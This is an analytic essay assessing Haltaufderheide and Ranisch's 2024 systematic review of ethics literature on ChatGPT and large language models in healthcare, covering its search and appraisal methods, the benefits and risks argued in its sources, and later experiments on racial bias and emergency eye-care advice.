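# The 2024 systematic review by Haltaufderheide and Ranisch on the ethics of ChatGPT and large language models in healthcare

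## How the review was made and how sound its method is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions and write. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such models. Doctors, nurses and researchers soon began to publish on its possible uses and harms in healthcare. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch (2024), in *The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare*, collected and organised what this early literature said about ethics. Their article is a systematic review, meaning a study that searches the literature by a stated procedure, selects by stated criteria and summarises what it finds. It was published in npj Digital Medicine on 8 July 2024 and covers 53 records, a term for any texts included in a review, such as studies, letters or editorials.

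Joschka Haltaufderheide and Robert Ranisch are medical ethicists at the University of Potsdam in Germany, where Ranisch is junior professor of medical ethics with a focus on digitisation. When they began, there were already papers on single problems such as false medical information, patient data entered into a commercial service, and racial and gender bias. They could not find a systematic overview, and they thought the gap mattered because plans to build LLMs into health systems were moving quickly. They asked where people had tested or proposed LLMs in medicine and healthcare in ways that raise ethical issues, and which outcomes, opportunities, risks, benefits and possible harms matter ethically.

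Haltaufderheide and Ranisch searched the literature in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. They posted a preprint, a version made public before peer review, in March 2024, and the journal version followed in July. By then the search was a year old, and the newest OpenAI model in the literature it covers is GPT-4.

### Search and selection

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch wrote a protocol, a plan of the review's methods, and registered it in PROSPERO, an international register of systematic reviews. Registration lets outsiders check whether reviewers later changed their methods. They searched six databases: MEDLINE and Embase for medicine, CINAHL for nursing, PsycInfo for psychology, the Philosopher's Index, and IEEE Xplore for engineering. They also searched preprint servers, because preprints are common in technical fields and because even a short publication delay would have kept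 relevant work out of the databases. Only the review's own preprint names these servers, which were arXiv, medRxiv, bioRxiv, TechRxiv and OSF Preprints.

The review searched for texts that contained "ChatGPT", "LLM" or "large language model", together with a form of "ethics" or "moral". The search string had no term for health, so the authors picked out the medical texts by hand.

Searches of this kind usually cover titles, abstracts and index terms, not full texts. The search could therefore miss a paper that measured racial bias in a model's medical advice, or counted its dangerous answers, if the abstract never used the word "ethical". It could also miss a paper that named only a particular model, such as Med-PaLM, or used the terms "generative AI" or "chatbots". *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026) used a much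 broader search to find systematic reviews on a similar subject. Its search string included "concern", "equity", "racial", "barrier" and "limitation", and a list of model names. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's narrower string probably skewed their 53 records towards texts that already treated their subject as an ethical one. It also weakens any conclusion about what the literature lacks. For example, they remark on a lack of real-world applications, but their search would not have found a report of a hospital pilot that didn't mention ethics.

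Haltaufderheide and Ranisch left out work concerned solely with medical education, academic writing, authorship or plagiarism because they considered these problems not specific to health. They kept an article by Currie on academic integrity because it also discusses clinical uses, and the review draws on it often.

The search gave 796 hits, or 738 without duplicates. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch read 158 texts in full and kept 53. Both independently screened the titles and abstracts of 73 records, a tenth of the total, to test and refine their criteria. After a joint discussion, Haltaufderheide screened the rest alone. They call this a modified rapid review approach, a type of review that gives up some of the usual checks for speed. The article does not report how often the two agreed on the shared sample, so readers cannot tell how much the selection depends on one person's judgement.

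### Coding and synthesis

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch independently coded 10% of the material to develop the coding scheme. Haltaufderheide then coded the rest, and the two discussed the results in three sessions.

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch combined the texts by meta-aggregation, coding the statements in each text and grouping the codes into broader categories. For example, Buzzaccarini and colleagues, in a letter on aesthetic medicine, argue for robust expert oversight when an LLM informs patients. Page and colleagues, in an editorial on microbial genomics, want researchers to check a model's output strictly and validate it again. A coder might mark the first passage "expert checks information for patients" and the second "researcher revalidates output", then place both under "human oversight". The reviewers began with categories for actors, values, properties of the device, arguments,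 recommendations and conclusions, and refined them until further coding added nothing new.

Sorting coded statements into categories is a reasonable way to find out which themes a literature contains, but a poor way to find out which claims are true, because a statement from an editorial adds as much to a category as one from an experiment. The review also charts the relative weight of each ethical issue in each field of use, based on the number of codes. The chart therefore measures how often an issue comes up in the records, not how common or serious the problem is in practice.

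### The 53 records

The authors list every record with its type and its peer-review status. The counts below come from that list.

| Type of record | Peer-reviewed | Preprint | Not peer-reviewed | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical article | 3 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Theoretical article | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Letter | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Editorial | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Review | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
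| Commentary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unspecified | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **22** | **17** | **4** | **53** |

Only ten of the 53 records, and only three of the 16 empirical ones, had certainly passed peer review. However, the review's reference list links eight of the preprints, all of them empirical, to later journal versions. A ninth preprint, Sallam's *The Utility of ChatGPT as an Example of Large Language Models* (2023), also has a peer-reviewed version, which Haltaufderheide and Ranisch cite separately in their introduction. The review still lists and cites all nine in preprint form, and authors often change a paper during peer review.

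Sallam's paper raises another difficulty because it is also a systematic review. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch label four records as reviews, and a fifth, by Stewart and colleagues on emergency triage, has "a systematic review" in its title although they list it as theoretical. A review repeats claims from the papers it covers. If one of those papers is also among the 53, the same claim can be coded twice and look like independent agreement. The article does not describe any check for this overlap.

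The review also contains a small citation error. Its citations for the 23 original articles include Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), an article on the ethics of ChatGPT in healthcare. The list of records instead includes a preprint by Yeung and colleagues on a test for racial bias. The list is almost certainly right, because the journal published the article by Wang and colleagues on 11 August 2023, after the search. The error does not affect the total of 53.

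The review lists ChatGPT for 47 of its 53 records. By first author's affiliation, 25 records come from North America, 13 from Asia (six from the west of the continent, four from the east and three from the south), 11 from Europe and four from Australia. None comes from Africa or Latin America. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch name this as a limitation and give an example of what the review may have missed as a result. Many of the records express the hope that LLMs will narrow gaps in access to care in poorer countries, but few discuss the economic dominance of Western companies or the effect of training data drawn mostly from Western populations. For this reason among others, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch do not regard their overview as exhaustive.

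### The ratings by Yarar and colleagues

Yarar and colleagues, most of them at Newcastle University, independently assessed the review's method in an umbrella review (a systematic review of systematic reviews) published in May 2026. They rated 42 reviews using AMSTAR-2, a 16-question checklist for judging how well a systematic review was conducted, and GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is.

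Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's review received "critically low" on AMSTAR-2, the lowest of four grades. Of the 41 other reviews assessed, 39 received the same grade and two received "low". On GRADE, their review and eight others received "low", while the remaining 33 received "very low".

Shea, Reeves and colleagues, who developed the checklist, name seven critical items in *AMSTAR 2* (2017): 2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. A review with a flaw in one of these items is rated "low", and a review with flaws in more than one is rated "critically low". They write that a review rated "critically low" "should not be relied on to provide an accurate and comprehensive summary". The next table compares the ratings on six of the critical items, and on the two items about double-checking, with what the article reports.

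| Item | Critical | Rating | What Haltaufderheide and Ranisch report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Protocol set in advance | Yes | Partial | A protocol in PROSPERO |
| 4. Comprehensive search | Yes | Partial | Six databases, preprint servers and the full string; no mention of following up reference lists or consulting experts |
| 5. Selection in duplicate | No | No | A shared 10% sample, without a figure for agreement |
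| 6. Data extraction in duplicate | No | No | A shared 10% sample, without a figure for agreement |
| 7. List of excluded studies, with reasons | Yes | No | No list in the article of the 105 full texts left out |
| 9. Assessment of bias in the sources | Yes | Partial | Peer-review status and conflicts of interest |
| 13. Bias taken into account in the interpretation | Yes | No | A general remark that many sources were preprints |
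| 15. Check for publication bias | Yes | No | Nothing; the review has no statistical synthesis |

Of the other items, the review received a "yes" for its research question and for declaring its own interests, and a "partial" for describing its records. It received a "no" for explaining its choice of study designs, reporting who funded the records, and discussing the differences between them. Items 11 and 12 apply only to meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results, which the review did not include.

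These ratings follow the tables in the umbrella review because its text does not always match them. For example, the text lists 24 reviews, including Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's, as meeting item 3, but it describes item 8. The two labels seem to be swapped.

The marks for items 5 and 6 are open to question. For these items, AMSTAR's published checklist accepts a sample checked by both reviewers if they agree at least 80% of the time. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch took such a sample but did not report how often they agreed. The commentary *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews* calls it unclear how to rate item 5 when reviewers do not mention their agreement. Shea and colleagues are stricter and say the answer should be "no" when information is missing, and the marks are correct by that rule.

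Yarar and colleagues' "no" on item 15 is harder to defend, because the official checklist has a separate answer for reviews without a meta-analysis. It does not seem to have affected the grade. The two reviews that they rated "low" also have a "no" on items 7 and 15, and if item 15 had counted, those two critical flaws would have made the grade "critically low". So the "critically low" grade for Haltaufderheide and Ranisch results from items 7 and 13. If the raters had accepted the remark about preprints as enough for item 13, the grade would have been "low". Their refusal looks fair, since the remark does not identify any finding that the weakness of the sources might change.

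The GRADE result deserves less attention. Yarar and colleagues started every review at "low" because none contained randomised trials, then adjusted the rating according to several criteria. They credited this review with a "large effect", but it reports no effect sizes, so it is unclear what they meant.

### Whether the checklist fits an ethics review

Shea and colleagues designed AMSTAR-2 for reviews of healthcare interventions, such as drugs or operations. They call their list of critical items a suggestion and invite users to change it for other settings. The questions about bias fit a review of ethics literature least well. For non-randomised studies, they cover problems such as confounding, where some other difference between groups of patients explains the result. Such questions do not apply to an editorial on patient privacy.

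There is no agreed way to judge the quality of ethical literature. Mertz (2019), in *How to tackle the conundrum of quality appraisal in systematic reviews*, examined three approaches and found none that works in general. Reviewers can score a whole text against a checklist of good reporting, but how clearly an article is written doesn't show whether its argument is good. They can rely on peer review, which is easy to apply but shows little about any single claim. Or they can assess each argument on its merits, which Mertz thinks suits the material best, but this takes a great deal of time and competent people will disagree about the verdicts. Of 84 earlier reviews of ethical literature, only 20 addressed quality appraisal, and five of those only explained why they would not attempt it. A 2026 review of robots in the care of older people, *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, still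 finds no accepted criteria for synthesising such material. Kahrass, Gastmans and colleagues (2023), in *Checklist for proper REporting of SystEmatic ReViews in Ethics (RESERVE)*, supplied a 22-item standard for ethics reviews, but it covers only what reviewers should report, and it came out five months after Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's search.

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch cite Mertz and take what they call a hybrid approach. They list each record's peer-review status and declared conflicts of interest, and they undertake to engage critically with the claims as they report them. Mertz considers peer-review status an acceptable minimum standard for a review that only aims to describe which ethical issues a literature raises, which is mostly this review's aim. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch do engage critically with the claims, but only to a limited extent. In the passage on diagnosis, for example,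 they point out that doctors also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between an LLM and existing practice, a comparison missing from the records.

The defence based on the nature of ethical literature does not, however, cover the 16 empirical records. Established methods exist for appraising empirical studies, as Mertz himself notes, but Haltaufderheide and Ranisch did not apply them. The effect is visible in the statement that current systems "seem to perform well" when they guide laypeople, which rests on one empirical preprint, one review and one letter but does not indicate which is which.

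The defence also doesn't excuse the missing list of excluded texts or the reliance on one screener, which would matter in a review of any subject. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch used a more thorough method when they and two colleagues reviewed the ethics of robot-assisted surgery. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) describes two people independently screening every title, abstract and full text. The team also followed up citations and consulted experts. It gave more weight to the 21 of its 66 records that had passed peer review and were rich in content. It then checked, among other things, whether the factual claims in arguments were supported by data and whether other literature contradicted them. That review took 26 months from search to publication, against 12 for the review of LLMs. Speed was valuable in 2023, when the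 technology was changing from month to month, and it probably explains much of the difference in care.

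## Benefits and risks argued in the commentaries and theoretical papers

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch label only 16 of their 53 records as empirical articles. Most of the other 37 are letters, editorials, commentaries, theoretical papers and reviews that set out their writers' hopes and fears about LLMs. The labels are only a rough guide to what each paper contains. Perlis's letter applies GPT-4 to the choice of the next antidepressant in major depression, and Schmälzle and Wilcox's theoretical article describes a working system for writing health messages. Hosseini and colleagues' paper counts as empirical, but it is an exploratory survey about using ChatGPT and does not test the model.

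An argument can show that a harm is possible by setting out the steps that would lead to it. It can also give reasons why the harm matters and identify conflicts between values, such as between tailoring advice to a patient and keeping that patient's data private. Finding out how often a harm occurs or how large a benefit is takes measurement. For example, a letter can explain how an invented drug dose might reach a patient, but researchers would have to check real answers to learn whether this happens in one case in ten or one in ten thousand.

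Forecasts in the review are easy to mistake for findings. For instance, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch write that Currie "notes" that predicting health outcomes is "very likely" to improve them. This is a forecast, and it comes from an article about academic integrity.

### Clinical use

Several records propose using LLMs for prediction and triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Connor and O'Neill, writing on sports medicine, suggest training a model further on medical records, clinical notes and specialist literature to support a first diagnosis. Stewart and colleagues review programs that use notes taken when a patient arrives at an emergency department to predict, for example, whether the patient will need admission or has an infection. They hope these programs will shorten stays in overcrowded departments, but they point out that medical notes often differ from the text used to train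 the models, so the accuracy of predictions from them is hard to know in advance.

Sallam adds that a wrong output can give a clinician a false justification for a dangerous decision. This is the main worry about hallucination, which means confidently producing statements that are false or have no basis in the data. An LLM builds its answer from likely continuations of text, so a false answer can read as well as a true one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* urges clinicians to separate a model's fluency from its reliability, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Harm to a patient therefore usually requires both an error by the model and a clinician who believes it. Currie similarly says that, without guidelines or controls, the outcome depends on whether clinicians can spot inaccurate information.

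In consultations, the main benefit proposed in the records is better communication. Currie suggests translation for patients who speak another language. The review cites Harrer's *Attention is not all you need* (2023), among others, for the idea that LLMs could put medical jargon into simpler words. Buzzaccarini and colleagues want patients to receive reliable information on the risks and likely results of aesthetic procedures.

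Ali and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Abdulai and Hung all raise the corresponding fear of a loss of personal care. Li, Zhang and Chen, in a letter on colorectal surgery, expect a shift in power because patients may come to see their doctors as less knowledgeable. This shift would not obviously be harmful. Elsewhere the review presents better-informed patients as a gain in autonomy, and a doctor's loss of authority may be part of the same change.

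Haltaufderheide and Ranisch also report that trust requires patients to know about and consent to an LLM's part in the conversation, and that this consent may be hard to get. Yarar and colleagues say the review is one of only nine, out of their 42, that discuss consent to the collection of personal data, but the passage is about consent to an LLM's role in communication, not to data collection.

Twelve records discuss diagnosis and express the hope that LLMs will make it faster, cheaper and more accurate by finding patterns in large amounts of unstructured data. Their most common objection is that a model may be less accurate for groups of patients who rarely appear in its training data, because it has fewer examples of how disease presents in them. Ferrara, in a preprint on bias in LLMs, argues that such selective accuracy could harm people who already receive worse care. He also expects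 models to favour certain treatments over others, which would benefit some groups at the expense of others.

Nobody can readily trace how an LLM arrived at a diagnosis, so a doctor who adopts it may be unable to give the patient a reason for it. Both Sallam and Ali et al. make this argument, and Haltaufderheide and Ranisch add that trust between doctor and patient may suffer. Asking the model for its reasons would not fully solve the problem, because the explanation could be a hallucination.

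Some records contain the stronger claim that LLMs cannot reproduce clinical reasoning at all. Only tests of the models can settle this, and the answer may change with each new model.

Six records propose LLMs for planning treatment. Arslan suggests personal advice on nutrition, exercise and psychological support for people with obesity, and Cheng and colleagues suggest treatment recommendations based on a patient's symptoms, disease severity and other illnesses. The records warn that a model may lack current research, treatment guidelines or knowledge of the local health system. Yarar and colleagues give the example of antimicrobial drugs, where the right choice depends partly on which microbes are present locally. Some of these limits were specific to products of the time. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, for instance, had no internet access and no training data from after September 2021.

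Five of the six records also raise privacy concerns. To get personal advice, patients have to enter personal information, and with a public service such as ChatGPT, that information goes to a company. More detailed information allows more specific advice but also exposes more of the patient's life. In *My Doctor, the Chatbot?* (2026), a University of Potsdam interview, Ranisch points out that chatbots, unlike therapists, are not bound by confidentiality.

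The review treats privacy as a single concern, but Yarar and colleagues distinguish three ways it can fail. A model may leak examples from its training data, someone may infer private facts from its output, or supposedly anonymous records may still identify a patient. A hospital that runs its own model would avoid sending data to an outside company but would still face all three risks.

### Patient support

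In the second field, laypeople use the LLM themselves. Kavian and colleagues compare this change with the arrival of the internet as a source of medical information. Other writers hope that quick, understandable answers will improve people's knowledge of health and let them make decisions more independently. They also suggest that LLMs could help people assess symptoms, adjust their habits during an illness or decide what to do in an emergency.

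When patients use a model directly, no professional checks the output before they act on it, so a hallucination is less likely to be caught. Another criticism in the records is that the models lack "situational awareness", meaning that they do not take account of a person's medical history or social circumstances. Most models of the time did not prompt users for missing details, and a small change in the wording of a question could change the answer. A doctor who hears about a headache can ask when it began and whether the patient has had one like it before, whereas a chatbot that answers the question exactly as typed may give advice that is sensible for most people but dangerous for that patient.

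Haltaufderheide and Ranisch report that the acceptability of such uses varies by medical field. In their account, studies in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) and infectious disease found ChatGPT's answers short on detail but not harmful, while work in pharmacology and mental health points to greater risks. They give little evidence for this contrast. They cite only an experiment in otolaryngology by Suresh and colleagues for the first claim, and a letter by Zhong and colleagues and an editorial by Jairoun and colleagues for the second. The difference may therefore be due more to the type of publication than to the medical field, since letters and editorials can discuss possible harms that no one has observed in ChatGPT's answers.

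### Support of professionals and researchers

Agreement among the records is strongest on paperwork. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch describe a consensus that LLMs could streamline clinical work, citing 11 records. Hosseini and colleagues describe LLMs filling in forms in advance, turning voice recordings into clinical notes and combining existing notes. Harrer expects professionals to spend the time they save on more valuable medical work.

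The review mentions one condition for using the models in documentation, large-scale integration with clinical data systems, but no risks. Yet an invented drug in a discharge summary could mislead every doctor who later reads it, and the summary contains the same kind of data that raises data protection concerns in the reviewed papers on treatment planning. The promised time savings are also uncertain because someone has to check the text. Yarar and colleagues cite a later review that found that such checking slowed clinical workflows.

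According to the records, LLMs could help researchers by summarising evidence, assisting with study design and drafting consent forms in plain language. Guo and colleagues present ProteinChat, a system that lets users upload a protein's structure and ask questions about it.

The review cites De Angelis, Baglivo and colleagues (2023), *ChatGPT and the rise of large language models*, for the concern about deskilling, that researchers might rely too much on LLMs and lose skills of their own. Deskilling could also weaken human oversight, because a researcher who no longer summarises studies may become worse at noticing a bad summary. The review applies this concern only to research, but Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) extend it to clinicians, listing the decline of clinical reasoning skills among the possible harms of LLMs.

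### Public health

Hopes that LLMs will improve public health are based largely on their low cost. Singh, in an editorial on mental health, argues that low- and middle-income countries could benefit most, because many people there get no treatment. Cheng and colleagues suggest using ChatGPT to scan news and social media for signs of an outbreak. Schmälzle and Wilcox propose using LLMs to write health messages, but warn that the same ability would help people who want to spread false ones.

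De Angelis and colleagues extend this concern to an AI-driven "infodemic". *The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination* traces the word to the SARS outbreak and uses it for the rapid spread of both accurate and misleading information. It also distinguishes disinformation, which people create or spread on purpose, from misinformation, which people pass on without knowing that it is false. Schmälzle and Wilcox warn about disinformation, but the harm De Angelis and colleagues describe could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. LLMs can produce large amounts of text with little effort, and if much of it is vague or wrong, readers may become confused and act in ways that damage their health. Low-quality papers could flood scientific journals in the same way. AI would then add to the information overload that health authorities have often hoped it would help them manage.

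This is a plausible account of how the harm could happen, but more false text leads to more harmful behaviour only if people see the text and believe it. A perspective article published five months after ChatGPT's release could offer little evidence on whether they do.

The remaining concern is that LLMs are expensive to build and adapt, which favours a small number of companies. Those companies set the prices, receive most of the revenue and have little reason to be open about their systems. They also choose the training data, which comes mostly from wealthy, English-speaking countries. This weakens Singh's hope, because the countries with the least healthcare would depend on a service priced by foreign companies and containing little knowledge about them.

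*ChatGPT sits the DFPH exam* places AI among the "commercial determinants of health", private business activities that significantly affect people's health. Yarar and colleagues found that only one of their 42 reviews, apparently Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's, mentioned a profit-driven lack of transparency. The concern has since become more pressing. In the 2026 interview with the University of Potsdam, Ranisch says that AI companies had long worked with clinics but now offer health products such as ChatGPT Health directly to the public.

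### How the review represents Harrer and Li

Harrer is chief innovation officer of the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, an Australian research funder. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch cite his article for concerns about patient data, safety and unequal care, but more often for benefits such as clearer communication and less paperwork. Harrer, however, opens his summary by warning that LLMs could spread misinformation on an unprecedented scale without human oversight and responsible design. Digital Health CRC's *New paper introduces ethics framework for use of generative AI in healthcare* quotes him as saying that LLMs "used to be boring and safe" and have become "exciting and dangerous", and presents the article as an ethical framework for their use, design and governance. Yet his article is not among the eight records the review cites for the demand for ethical guidelines. Each citation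 may be correct, but together they make him look more optimistic than he is.

The review is closer to *Ethics of large language models in medicine and medical research*, a 2023 comment by Li, Moon and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health. According to a summary in the newsletter Translational Tensors, they raise five concerns: bias, loss of trust in medical writing, authorship, the cost of access, and the privacy of the data users enter. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch cite the comment on trust, cost and privacy and, in relation to bias, on the narrow choice of training data.

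Li and colleagues are concerned that the author of a medical document has legal responsibilities, while an LLM cannot be held accountable for what it writes. This concern affects patients because it also applies to clinical notes. The review omits it, perhaps because Haltaufderheide and Ranisch excluded work solely about authorship.

### Accountability

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch name fairness, bias, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm), transparency and privacy as the recurring concerns in their sources. They do not name accountability (who must answer for a harmful output), and the word appears only in their article's reference list.

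Several passages touch on responsibility without specifying how to divide it between the doctor, the hospital and the company that made the model. Currie leaves it to clinicians to catch errors, which suggests that they would also be blamed for missing one. In the argument about opacity, doctors cannot justify a diagnosis. Three records call for "ethical and legal systems" to reduce the problems of LLM-supported diagnosis, and the discussion mentions professional duties towards patients.

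Some of the sources, including Li and colleagues, raise the issue of legal responsibility. Harrer calls for liability and accountability frameworks, according to The Medical Republic's *Ethical traps ahead for AI in health*. Yarar and colleagues list four reviews that deal with medicolegal accountability, meaning legal responsibility for medical care. The list includes Sallam's review but not Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's. An earlier version of Sallam's review is among Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's 53 records, so unless Sallam added the point only in the journal version, they had it in their material and did not report it.

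The omission is common, since 37 of the other 41 reviews are not on that list either, but it was avoidable. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) covered only 27 papers, and it assigned four of them to a category for accountability and legal issues and three to privacy.

Ranisch has since addressed the question directly in *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a 2026 conference abstract written with Wiliński on AI in healthcare generally. The abstract is about the responsibility gap that arises when an autonomous system causes an outcome for which it would be unfair to hold medical staff responsible. Some authors propose to close this gap through "responsibilisation", in which doctors voluntarily take on responsibility for what the AI has caused. Wiliński and Ranisch argue that doctors can do this, and perhaps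 should, by extending the obligations they already have towards their patients.

They set two conditions. The doctor must have the expertise to fulfil the duty, and the duty must belong to the doctor's professional role, whose legal and moral limits depend on the specialty. They warn that without such conditions, medical staff could become scapegoats, or responsibility could fall on people more or less at random.

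The expertise condition is hard to meet with LLMs. A doctor who cannot tell why a model gave an answer, or whether the answer is reliable for a particular patient, may not satisfy it, and the gap then remains. The proposal also requires a doctor to be involved, so it does not apply when someone follows a chatbot's advice at home. The abstract does not discuss the responsibilities of developers or hospitals.

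### Two gaps in the sources' arguments

In their passage on consultations, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch say the papers they reviewed leave it unclear where, when and how anyone would fit an LLM into care. This makes both the suggested benefits and the risks hard to assess. A translation tool that a nurse uses at the bedside, for instance, carries different risks from an app that a patient uses alone at night.

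Ranisch is more specific in the 2026 interview. He suggests that AI could summarise conversations on ward rounds, both for the patient's record and in plain language for the patient. He also imagines a doctor prescribing an avatar that asks a patient at home each day about medication, sleep and fever. These proposals are concrete enough to raise practical questions, such as who reads the patient's answers and how quickly someone responds to a fever. Such questions have become more urgent because clinical use of LLMs is growing faster than the systems for overseeing it, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *New Review Analyzes Risks and Strategies for Safe Use in Clinical Practice*.

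The sources also do not compare LLMs with existing care. They do not address when an LLM would do better than unaided diagnosis, which Zhong and colleagues observe is itself prone to error.

Whether an LLM helps patients will depend on the care they would otherwise receive. In a well-staffed hospital, the useful comparison is between the same doctors with and without an LLM. In the places Singh describes, the alternative may be no treatment, so a model could help even if it were much worse than a specialist. But it could also do harm, for example by falsely reassuring someone who would otherwise have travelled to a clinic. Supporting Singh's argument therefore requires evidence about what patients do after receiving the advice, as well as how accurate it is.

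## What the experiments tested and what later studies have found

The 16 empirical records in Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's review mostly measured the quality of a model's output. In most of them, researchers gave a model written questions, invented cases or published texts, and specialists graded the answers. None was a trial in patient care, so these studies cannot show whether patients did better or worse with an LLM. A few had other aims. Almazyad and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4 to write scenarios for an expert panel on palliative care for children and to summarise the panel's discussions.

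Most of the models tested were versions of ChatGPT from late 2022 and the first half of 2023. All are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The experiments' designs are still relevant because researchers test newer models in much the same way. The review's account of the experiments also differs in places from the original papers.

### Racial bias

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch write that an experiment by Yeung and colleagues shows racial bias against Black patients in two models, ChatGPT and Foresight. They cite no other experiment on bias in their results. Their other sources on bias are theoretical papers, reviews, letters and a commentary.

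In *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use*, Au Yeung, Kraljevic and colleagues (2023) mainly wanted to compare how well two models suggest diagnoses: the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and Foresight, a model from King's College London trained on real hospital records. They wrote 35 imaginary patient histories and asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses. Five clinicians judged whether each suggestion was relevant rather than correct, because they often disagreed about which diagnosis was correct. For both models, 93% of the first suggestions were relevant. Across all five suggestions, 83% of Foresight's and 78% of ChatGPT's were relevant. The clinicians also found that ChatGPT had missed at least one crucial diagnosis in 21 of the 35 cases. The main text gives no such count for Foresight, which members of the same team had helped to build.

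The test for racial bias was separate and much smaller. Au Yeung and colleagues asked both models to choose a painkiller for chest pain, once for a White patient and once for a Black patient. Both models chose a weaker drug for the Black patient.

The team does not report in the main text how many times it repeated the question, and a chatbot's answer can change from one attempt to the next. If a model recommended the stronger drug half of the time regardless of race, it would still recommend the weaker drug for only the Black patient in a quarter of tests with one attempt per patient. Chance is a less likely explanation because the two models agreed, but a single scenario cannot show how large the difference is or whether it extends to other decisions.

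The Foresight result also means something different from the ChatGPT result, because Foresight forecasts what is likely to come next in a patient's record. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that the weaker painkiller could reflect bias among clinicians, and they cite earlier research that found racial differences in prescribing. If so, Foresight may have predicted unequal treatment correctly, but its predictions would be a bad guide to how patients should be treated. Foresight also suggested cocaine use as a cause of the chest pain only for the White patient, probably because of patterns in the hospital's population.

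The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that two models gave a Black patient a worse recommendation in one scenario. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch fairly call it an "insightful example", but the general statement that the models "exhibit racial bias" needs more evidence, some of which they already had. Their 53 records include an experiment by Pal and colleagues on whether language models amplify bias against groups defined by more than one characteristic, but they do not cite it for any finding. Their introduction also cites an evaluation of racial and gender bias in GPT-4 by Zack and colleagues, which came out after their search.

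A better design changes only the patient's race, gender or economic status and compares the model's answers with those of doctors. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested two chatbots this way. In some scenarios, the chatbots changed their recommendations when the patient's characteristics changed. Some, but not all, of these differences matched those among physicians. The researchers caution that they, too, used only a small number of cases.

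The wider evidence is mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a later systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. In one, GPT-3.5 invented patient histories and skewed diagnoses by race when it wrote medical reports. Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented groups, but Ito and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in the accuracy of its diagnoses. These results are compatible because a model can diagnose all groups equally accurately and still recommend fewer scans for some patients, a bias that a test of diagnosis alone would miss.

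The concern remains with newer models. Esmaeilzadeh (2025), in *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on five written cases. The models systematically underestimated how appropriate treatment was for elderly patients and gave too little attention to culture in end-of-life cases. This is again evidence that the problem exists, but five cases give little indication of its size.

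### Emergency advice for laypeople

For *Assessment of ChatGPT in the preclinical management of ophthalmological emergencies* (2023), Knebel, Priglinger and colleagues wrote ten one-sentence complaints of the kind a patient might type, such as "I suddenly can't see with my left eye." They entered each one five times into the free March 2023 version of ChatGPT, then asked a follow-up question, usually about how urgent the problem was and what to do before seeing a doctor.

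ChatGPT's advice matched the authors' urgency rating in 41 of the 47 conversations that covered urgency (87.2%) and overstated the urgency in the other six. Yet the authors judged that following the advice could harm a patient in 16 of all 50 conversations (32%).

Part of the explanation is that good advice involves more than sending someone to a doctor quickly. One complaint was about a colleague with mortar dust in his eye, an alkali burn that needs rinsing at once. ChatGPT got the urgency right all five times, but the researchers rated all five conversations as potentially harmful. In two of them, it left out or badly understated the need to rinse the eye. The scoring was also generous, because "as soon as possible" counted as correct both for emergencies and for problems that could wait until later the same day.

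Haltaufderheide and Ranisch report from this preprint only that ChatGPT could not reliably prioritise urgency. That fits the criticism of vague wording, but they omit the 87.2% and the more worrying 32%. Three of the ten complaints produced 14 of the 16 potentially harmful conversations, so a different set of ten could have given a figure very different from 32%.

Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm repeated the test in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025), using the same ten complaints and two newer models, one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

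| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful answers | 32% | 50% | 38% |
| Answers with wrong information | 24% | 60% | 46% |
| Answers with conflicting information | 36% | 40% | 30% |
| Correct urgency, where assessed | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| Correct diagnosis, where the model gave a single one | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Median number of possible diagnoses | 3 | 6 | 6 |
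| Answers that asked the user a question | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The newer models may not be more dangerous than GPT-3.5, even though their results look worse. The researchers graded the old and new answers more than two years apart, so they left the old results out of their statistical tests. The urgency scores also cover different conversations, because the researchers assessed urgency only where the model had first told the user unconditionally to see a doctor. This happened in 47 conversations with GPT-3.5 but only about 30 with each newer model. The newer models also gave longer lists of possible diagnoses, which may have given them more chances to include something wrong.

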